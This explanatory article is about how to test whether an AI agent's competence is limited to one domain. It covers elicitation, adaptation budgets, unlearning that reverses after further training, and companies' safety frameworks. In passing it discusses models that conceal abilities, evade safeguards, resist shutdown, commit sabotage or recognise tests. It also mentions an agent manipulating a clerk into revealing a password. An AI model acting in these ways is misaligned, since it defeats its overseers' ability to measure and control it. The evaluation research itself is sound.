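The easiest change is to put the missing facts in the prompt. For the warehouse, these would be the forklift's turning circle, the size of the racks and the width of the doors, but not a layout. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, did this with science questions. They extracted the general facts from the written reasoning of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, and gave them to weaker models along with the question. On a difficult multiple-choice test,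 a small Qwen model's score rose from 35.3% to 47.2%. With facts extracted from its own reasoning, it scored 34.2%, so the longer prompt didn't cause the improvement. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to limits in reasoning. A version of the same model with extra training in maths and science reasoning reached 54.5% with the same facts.

A rise at this stage suggests that the agent lacked facts, but it may have known them and failed to recall them. Li and colleagues tested the Qwen model and a maths-trained version of it on facts that the maths-trained version had used, and the two scored almost the same (72.3% and 73.0%). Yet on another test, the original model scored 63.7% when given facts that the maths-trained version had recalled and 59.0% when given facts that the original had recalled itself. Maths training seems to have made the model better at recalling relevant facts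 without teaching it more science.

The assessor should therefore also ask the agent for each fact directly. If the agent can state the forklift's turning circle but leaves it out of the plan, it doesn't lack that knowledge. Attaching the whole forklift manual, instead of just the three measurements that matter, tests whether the agent can find those measurements itself.

The next step is to add worked examples from other warehouses, so that the agent can't copy the answer. If performance rises at this step, it often means that the agent could already do the job but had misunderstood what people wanted. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) notes that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?". One example shows which kind of answer to give. If a model assigns equal probability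 to eight interpretations and the example fits only one, the example removes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty without teaching the model any arithmetic.

The assessor can then restate the problem in terms of a subject the agent handles well. A purchasing agent may have read a lot about packing shipments, so the warehouse could become a lorry, the racks crates, and the aisle a lane that must stay clear to the doors. If the score rises, the agent has the necessary operation but wasn't applying it to buildings. Like the route-finder that can't represent an office, it has trouble putting the problem into a form it can use. If the score stays low, the agent may lack the operation, or the new wording may have made the problem harder. Giving both versions to a few people would show whether they are equally difficult.

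### How much further training to allow

The last check is to train the agent on the new task and test it on problems that weren't in the training set. The assessor has to decide in advance how much training to allow. That amount, together with the data and prompting allowed, is the adaptation budget.

A claim that a model can't do something has no definite meaning unless it specifies how much training or other help the model gets. Almost any language model could learn to plan warehouses with enough training, and many capable models would seem unable to do it without help. In this invented example, three agents each attempt 100 warehouse problems, and a score of 70% counts as competent. Each row includes the help given in the rows above it.

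| Help given | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Measurements in the prompt | 11% | 70% | 13% |
| Worked examples | 13% | 73% | 20% |
| Problem restated as loading a lorry | 14% | 74% | 22% |
| 50 training examples | 76% | 78% | 30% |
| 5,000 training examples | 81% | 83% | 75% |

Agent B lacked only the measurements. Agent A hardly improved until it had some training, and then it improved greatly. Fifty examples are unlikely to teach warehouse planning from nothing, so A probably had the ability already and something was suppressing it. Agent C improved slowly and needed thousands of examples, which probably taught it something new. With only 100 problems, differences of three or four points could be due to chance.

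If the budget covers prompts but no training, A and C cannot plan warehouses. If it includes 50 training examples, only C cannot. If it includes 5,000, all three can. A report that calls C "unable" without giving the number of training examples therefore leaves out what a reader most needs.

The right budget depends on who will use the verdict. The purchasing manager will never retrain the agent, so she only needs to know what it can do with good instructions and the right documents. A company that fine-tunes its agent on each month's orders should allow at least a year's worth of such training. The head of security has to allow for whatever someone with access to the weights could afford. In each case, the assessor should state the number and kind of examples, the training method, the number of prompts tried and the score that counts as success.

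Adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one, according to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*.

### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

Agents A and C started with the same score, so that score couldn't reveal which of them already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues propose to measure how much a model takes in as it trains. Before the model learns from each example, one records its loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right answer. A model that gives the right answer a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits. The excess description length is then:

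EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model has trained on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two agents must each pick the best of four layouts, and both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits. One agent's loss drops to 0.2 after the first of 1,000 examples and stays there, so its EDL is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 bits. The other's falls evenly from 2.0 to 0.4 over the 1,000 examples. Its average loss is 1.2, so its EDL is 1,000 × (1.2 − 0.4) = 800 bits. The first agent needed little more than a hint, while the second had to learn how to choose a layout. *Bits That Count* reports that when training brings out an ability instead of teaching it, a few bits from one example can in many cases unlock much of a real model's best performance.

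A high EDL doesn't show whether training taught new facts or new reasoning, so the assessor still has to try supplying the facts in the prompt. The result also depends on the training method. Early gains may come only from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring just the answers themselves.

If training fails to raise the score, the training procedure may be at fault. Hofstätter and colleagues build models with hidden abilities to check whether a technique can find an ability they know is there. Before reporting that training didn't help, an assessor should show that the same procedure works on such a model.

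### Models that never read about the subject

Developers have tried to create lasting limits by keeping knowledge out of a model. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from a full collection of text, and others from a collection without documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter looked for technical terms from a list and removed about 8% of the documents.

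The researchers tested the models on related but harmless facts. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public multiple-choice test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also had the models judge each answer without seeing the others, and in that format the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not appear to drop.

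O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on text about the missing subject. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models remained after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, the most they tried. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, had failed within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't close the gap either.

That is an unusually large adaptation budget for such a test, but it is only about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens in the models' original training. O'Brien and colleagues say that it is not very large in absolute terms. Their models were also small, and the tests covered factual knowledge, not practical skill.

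Supplying the information in the prompt worked much faster. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract accompanied the question. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so this shows that the models could read and use unfamiliar facts, but not that they could have carried out a long project with them.

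### Finer filters and removable parts

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than normal in biology, but no worse in other subjects.

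Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse medical questions, and a token-filtered model learned this better than an unfiltered one. The filtered model has two separate limits, because removing the refusal would still leave it with very little medical knowledge.

Filtering requires a new training run for every version of a model. Developers can instead train one model on everything, but make it store what it learns about a chosen subject in parts they can remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with biology in a small model trained on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could adjust only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer, and the researchers set those to zero after training. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary one, as many as a model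 whose training data had left out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch on any combination, so one customer's model might include virology while another's doesn't. Across models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching a module off had much the same effect as leaving its subject out of the training data. The effect on the missing subject grew with model size.

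Roland and colleagues used an adaptation budget of 512 passages, or about half a million tokens, for each missing subject. They expect that substantially more data or computing power would partly restore the knowledge, even in models that had never seen it. They also warn that if an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. Blackmail, for example, seems harder to isolate in a module than virology, because the purchasing agent must still be able to tell a seller what will happen if he refuses an offer.

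### Unlearning and its reversal

A developer whose model has already learned a dangerous subject can try unlearning, which adjusts the weights to suppress that knowledge and make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the subject. Many methods achieve this on a test, but the effect often disappears after a little more training.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, compared nine unlearning methods with a method of their own. They worked with existing "mixture-of-experts" models, in which each layer has many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Jin and colleagues added new experts, moved knowledge of hazardous biology into them, and then removed them. These are the results for a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%:

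| Version | Before further training | After 250 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Strongest unlearning method | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Removed experts | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The further training was ordinary practice at following instructions, with the life sciences removed by Jin and colleagues. The unlearned model still recovered most of its score, so the knowledge must have remained in the model. Removing the experts worked less well in another model, whose score rose from 29.6% to 55.0% after further training.

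Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover the forgotten material when they train on separate, harmless data. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a model that had unlearned biology regained it after 13 million tokens, a seventh of what their own model needed. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) found a similar pattern in image classifiers, which are very different from language models. They looked inside the classifiers after applying 12 unlearning methods, and in most cases could restore most of the supposedly deleted information.

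An unlearned model's limitation is therefore closer to an added restriction than to missing knowledge, even if its developer describes the model as ignorant. An unlearned model and one that never had the knowledge may fail the first test equally badly, so an assessor can tell them apart only by allowing some further training.

### What remains when the knowledge has gone

All these methods limit what a model knows about a subject. None is designed to remove planning or the ability to predict what another person will do, and the general scores suggest that models mostly keep their ability to reason. Jin and colleagues tested three models with two hazardous subjects each. After they removed the experts and cleaned up the remaining knowledge, school arithmetic scores fell by 2.5 to 5.4 points in five of the six cases. In the sixth, they fell by 17.8 points, though further training reversed most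 of that loss. Arithmetic is a different ability from planning, which none of these experiments measured directly.

A shared operation would probably be much harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because only a small share of the training documents can teach it to a model. They contrast this with general tendencies such as rudeness, which filtering doesn't reliably prevent. Planning seems closer to these tendencies, since recipes, legal briefs and crime novels all contain examples of it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text makes a model better at medicine without containing any medical knowledge. For instance, an article about tracing a fault in an engine might teach a model to reason from symptoms to causes.

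A developer could therefore remove everything the purchasing agent has read about office security and still leave it able to work back from a goal and guess what a clerk will believe. The agent wouldn't know how companies usually protect their passwords, but it might soon learn if it had a search tool or if somebody pasted the company's own procedures into a message. Anyone who claims that the agent lacks this knowledge has to specify what it can read and how much further training the assessor allowed.

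## A complete assessment worked through with numbers

The vendor describes the manufacturer's purchasing agent as "limited to purchasing". Suppose an assessor tests this description. All the figures about the agent are invented.

The assessor treats the description as a claim about the system, meaning the language model together with the ordering software it always runs in. Before testing anything, the assessor writes down three boundaries that people at the company might care about:

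- Drawn by subject, the domain is buying industrial supplies, which includes ordering, freight scheduling and bargaining with suppliers.
- Drawn by operation, the domain is any work that consists mainly of planning or bargaining.
- Drawn by separability, the domain is everything the agent could learn to do well from 50 worked examples, given what it already knows and the facts each problem requires.

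The agent does a job well if it solves at least 70% of the problems.

### Eight kinds of work under four conditions

The assessor writes 200 problems for each of eight kinds of work. In salary bargaining, the agent has to agree on pay with a simulated job applicant. In hospital rostering, it assigns nurses to shifts, and in project planning, it puts the stages of opening a warehouse in a workable order. In legal drafting, it turns agreed terms into a contract clause. In chemistry, it identifies an unknown liquid from laboratory readings.

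The agent attempts the problems under four conditions, each of which keeps the changes made in the one before. In the first, the agent is as deployed, with a written instruction to discuss only purchasing and training from its developer to decline other work. In the second, the assessor obtains a version without either restriction. In the third, the assessor adds the necessary facts to the prompt, such as how long nurses must rest between shifts. In the fourth, the assessor trains a separate copy of the agent for each kind of work, using 50 worked examples that aren't among the 200 problems.

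| Kind of work | As deployed | Restrictions lifted | Facts supplied | After 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 91% | 91% | 93% | 94% |
| Freight scheduling | 84% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Supplier bargaining | 82% | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| Salary bargaining | 4% | 79% | 84% | 87% |
| Hospital rostering | 12% | 41% | 78% | 82% |
| Project planning | 15% | 58% | 76% | 81% |
| Legal drafting | 3% | 44% | 52% | 79% |
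| Chemistry | 2% | 18% | 27% | 33% |

The agent could bargain over salaries all along, and only the restrictions stopped it. In hospital rostering it mostly lacked facts. Legal drafting is harder to interpret. Fifty examples are too few to teach much contract law, so the agent could probably draft clauses already but didn't know what layout and wording the lawyers wanted. Nothing helped much with chemistry. The training procedure itself seems to work, since it raised legal drafting by 27 points. The assessor can therefore reasonably conclude that the agent lacks the ability in chemistry at this budget.

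Some of these scores are close to the threshold. The agent scored 76% in project planning. With 200 problems, the margin of error is about six points, so its true success rate could be from 70% to 82%. With only 100 problems, the range would extend down to about 68%, and the assessor couldn't be confident that the agent had passed.

The assessor also wants to know whether training on purchasing helped with the other work. The vendor still has the language model from before that training. With no restrictions and all the facts supplied, the earlier model scores 59% in rostering, 66% in salary bargaining, 51% in legal drafting and 27% in chemistry. After the purchasing training, scores were 19 points higher in rostering and 18 points higher in salary bargaining, but almost unchanged in law and chemistry.

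The assessor finds the neurons in the network that matter most when the agent works back from a delivery date. Disabling them lowers the rostering score by 22 points but hardly affects the agent's email summaries. Together with the transfer results, this suggests that the agent uses some of the same planning for gloves and for nurses. The boundary drawn by operation may therefore correspond to something in the network.

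### One table, three verdicts

The column with facts supplied is the best one for judging the agent's reasoning, because restrictions and missing information no longer get in the way. The three boundaries lead to three different verdicts on that column:

| Boundary | Passes inside it | Passes outside it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject: buying supplies | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | Not bounded |
| Operation: planning or bargaining | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 | Bounded |
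| Separability: learnable from 50 examples | 6 of 7 | 0 of 1 | Uneven inside the domain |

The assessor uses the last column of scores, measured after 50 examples, to set the boundary for separability. The agent passes at everything except chemistry, so the other seven kinds of work are inside the boundary. These include legal drafting, where the agent scores only 52% before the training. The assessor can't also use the last column for the verdict, because every kind of work inside the boundary would then pass by definition.

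This boundary uses only one of the two quantities in the separability ratio, the training that remains after the agent has learned purchasing. After the same 50 examples, the earlier model reaches 78% in legal drafting and the agent reaches 79%, so learning purchasing saved almost no training in legal drafting. By the full ratio, the two are separate domains, even though they are only 50 examples apart.

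The verdict by operation depends on which chemistry problems the assessor picked. Identifying a liquid takes little planning, but working out a series of reactions that produces a given solvent takes a lot, because a chemist works back from the solvent to the starting materials. If the assessor had chosen that task and the agent had scored 27% on it, chemistry would have fallen inside the boundary and the agent's competence would have been uneven there too.

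People at the company need different verdicts because they have different decisions to make. The purchasing manager wants to know what she can ask the product to do. She needs only the boundary by subject and the scores as deployed, which show that the agent does three purchasing jobs well and declines nearly everything else. But because the verdict is that its reasoning is not bounded by subject, she should not assume that it would be bad at other work if the vendor removed the restrictions.

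The finance director is thinking of giving the agent new jobs, such as scheduling the cleaners or negotiating a lease. He should use the boundary by operation, which predicts that the agent will do both jobs well if somebody supplies the facts. He can check this prediction with little effort before relying on it.

The head of security is concerned about misuse, so she needs the boundary drawn by separability. It shows that 50 examples would be enough for competent legal drafting but not for chemistry. But none of the eight sets of problems involves persuading a clerk to reveal a password. The high bargaining scores give her a reason to test that, but she would still have to run the test.

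### Writing the claim in a standard form

"Limited to purchasing" is too vague for anyone to prove it wrong. An assessor can write a verdict in a form that includes everything it depends on. This is the verdict by operation:

| Entry | What the assessor writes |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.1 of the agent, without its restrictions, in its usual ordering software |
| Domain and rule | Planning and bargaining on any subject, with the boundary drawn by operation |
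| Background | What the model learned in training, plus the facts each problem requires |
| Tools and permissions | Catalogue search, email with simulated parties, test orders up to €5,000 |
| Adaptation budget | Five wordings of each prompt, worked out on practice problems; no further training |
| Threshold | 70% of 200 problems in each of eight kinds of work |
| Date | 1 December 2026 |

The assessment shows that on 1 December 2026 this version of the agent, with these tools and no further training, passed in all six kinds of work that consist mainly of planning or bargaining and failed in the two that don't. These results are not enough to conclude that the agent cannot do law.

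The claim is useful because it could turn out to be wrong. If the finance director supplies all the facts needed to schedule machine maintenance and the agent scores 40%, the agent is not competent at planning as a whole, and the assessor has to narrow the domain.

Changing a single entry can also make the claim false:

- If the adaptation budget includes 50 examples, the agent passes in legal drafting at 79%, which is outside the domain.
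- If the vendor adds a tool that compares laboratory readings with a reference library, the chemistry score might rise from 27% to 81% although nobody has touched the model's weights.
- If the threshold is 80%, hospital rostering and project planning fail inside the domain.
- If the system includes the original restrictions, the agent fails in salary bargaining, rostering and project planning.

Each of these changes produces a new claim, and the old one remains true of the old arrangement. But people can be misled if they remember only the short version. A manager who recalls in June that "the agent can't do chemistry" may not know that it got the reference library in March. The written entries list the changes that should prompt a new test, including any update that the vendor installs automatically.

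### How AI companies sort dangerous abilities

AI developers have a similar problem when they decide what precautions a new model needs. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and the precautions each one requires. They also publish system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests and usually cover dangerous abilities under the framework's headings.

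Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these two if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Another threshold concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage in important settings, and the last the automation of research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

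OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an ability belongs on the list if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. None of these criteria describes a kind of reasoning. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has categories for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI research, along with one for harmful manipulation.

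The companies therefore draw most of their boundaries by the kind of harm an ability could cause. This works well when a harm requires several kinds of reasoning. Somebody developing a biological weapon, for example, has to recall facts, plan experiments, fix mistakes and obtain materials. If evaluators tested each of these separately, every result might look harmless, but Anthropic's higher threshold covers the whole job, from designing the agent to spreading it.

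A threshold for harm also has to specify who might cause it, which brings it close to the standard form. Anthropic's policy describes the well-funded team as having, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. It compares what they could do using the model with what they could do if the best AI available were from 2023. The team's resources serve as an adaptation budget, and the 2023 world serves as a background.

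The drawback is that a shared operation can improve without affecting any score the company tracks. If a model got much better at working out what people fear, its biology results might stay the same, and the *Preparedness Framework* has no tracked category for blackmail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, covers some of this by adding harmful manipulation and loss of control to cybersecurity and weapons.

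General improvements are recorded when they affect a harm on the list. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reports that tests of Astra, then an upcoming model, showed significant advances in both agentic coding (writing and running software with little supervision) and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Better programming has many uses besides attacking computers, but the cyber category let the company record one of its dangers.

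Some categories are closer to a boundary by operation. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI added research categories for abilities such as concealing what a model can do, evading safeguards and preventing a shutdown. Google DeepMind's framework includes levels of "instrumental reasoning", a kind of means-end reasoning, because a model good enough at it might undermine human control. These abilities could be dangerous whatever subject the model is working on.

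Anthropic's threshold for sabotage applies to systems that have some capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" and extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore reach the threshold when deployed inside an AI company and stay below it in a toy shop. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about sabotage by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists reasons why that might be wrong, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

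The absence of a finding may only mean that nobody looked. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy and robotics, but its evaluations concentrate on AI research for now, partly because AI research probably suits the strengths of current systems and partly because it is easier to assess. This priority is sensible, since the policy treats AI research as the field that could speed up all the other threats. But it leaves the columns for energy and robotics empty, like the head of security's column for passwords.

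The thresholds also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the *Risk Report* lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. On December 2, Anthropic's website still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. A statement that a model is "below the threshold" therefore needs a date and a version number.

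### Time horizons in different domains

The frameworks contain little about how a model's skill in one domain compares with its skill in another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has made such a comparison using human working time as a common unit. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model works.

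METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from published benchmark scores. Leaving aside an adjustment for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, its model of success is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β × log₂(t ÷ h)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how much harder tasks get as they get longer. On METR's own software tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling in length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would succeed on about 65% of 50-minute tasks, 50% of 100-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

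These were the results for the best models in early 2025:

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

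The gap between software and computer use has more than one possible explanation, so it may be weaker evidence of bounded competence than it looks. In the paper on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. A model that plans correctly but clicks in the wrong place has a problem with its tools, and an assessor shouldn't count that as poor reasoning. METR points out that inaccurate clicking might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models could read a web page's underlying structure.

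Horizons for computer use were doubling about as fast as those for software, so computer use was improving quickly but not catching up. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, or about 23 months at four months each, so METR describes computer use as about two years behind. A verdict that a model is poor at something may therefore soon be out of date, which makes the date one of the most important entries in the standard form.

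Video length doesn't work as a unit for measuring the horizon. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Length made so little difference that the horizon would have to exceed 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the test. METR suggests that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning, since the questions about them aren't longer.

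METR considers each benchmark's result noisy. Many benchmarks had no record of how long people took on the tasks, so METR had to estimate the times. The benchmarks mostly left out the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. A manufacturer couldn't use these results to predict how well its agent would schedule staff on a hospital ward.

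Equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems than shorter ones. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. We can't tell from Fithian's data whether computer use follows the same pattern. If it does, a horizon of 2 minutes may be less far behind one of 100 minutes than the factor of 50 suggests.

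An average can also hide a boundary inside a single domain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The purchasing agent's 52% in legal drafting could mean that it drafts payment clauses perfectly and liability clauses badly. The assessor should check for this before treating legal drafting as one kind of work.

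Differences within one subject can be as large as those between subjects. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the estimates from a general index of AI capability, so the exact factors are uncertain. METR would expect a gap in this direction, because benchmark tasks are usually tidier than real work and easier to score.

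METR's software measurements have changed considerably since the comparison between domains. In May 2026, METR began to warn that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Models continued to improve exponentially at some tasks but were weaker where success is hard to check. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

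The update suggests another place to draw a boundary, between work that a program can check and work that needs a person's judgement. A difference there is plausible because reinforcement learning is easier to apply when a program can score the answers. But this boundary wouldn't fit the purchasing agent's results very well. A program can check the name of an unknown liquid as easily as it can check a roster against the rules on rest, yet the agent does well at rostering and names the liquid correctly only 27% of the time.
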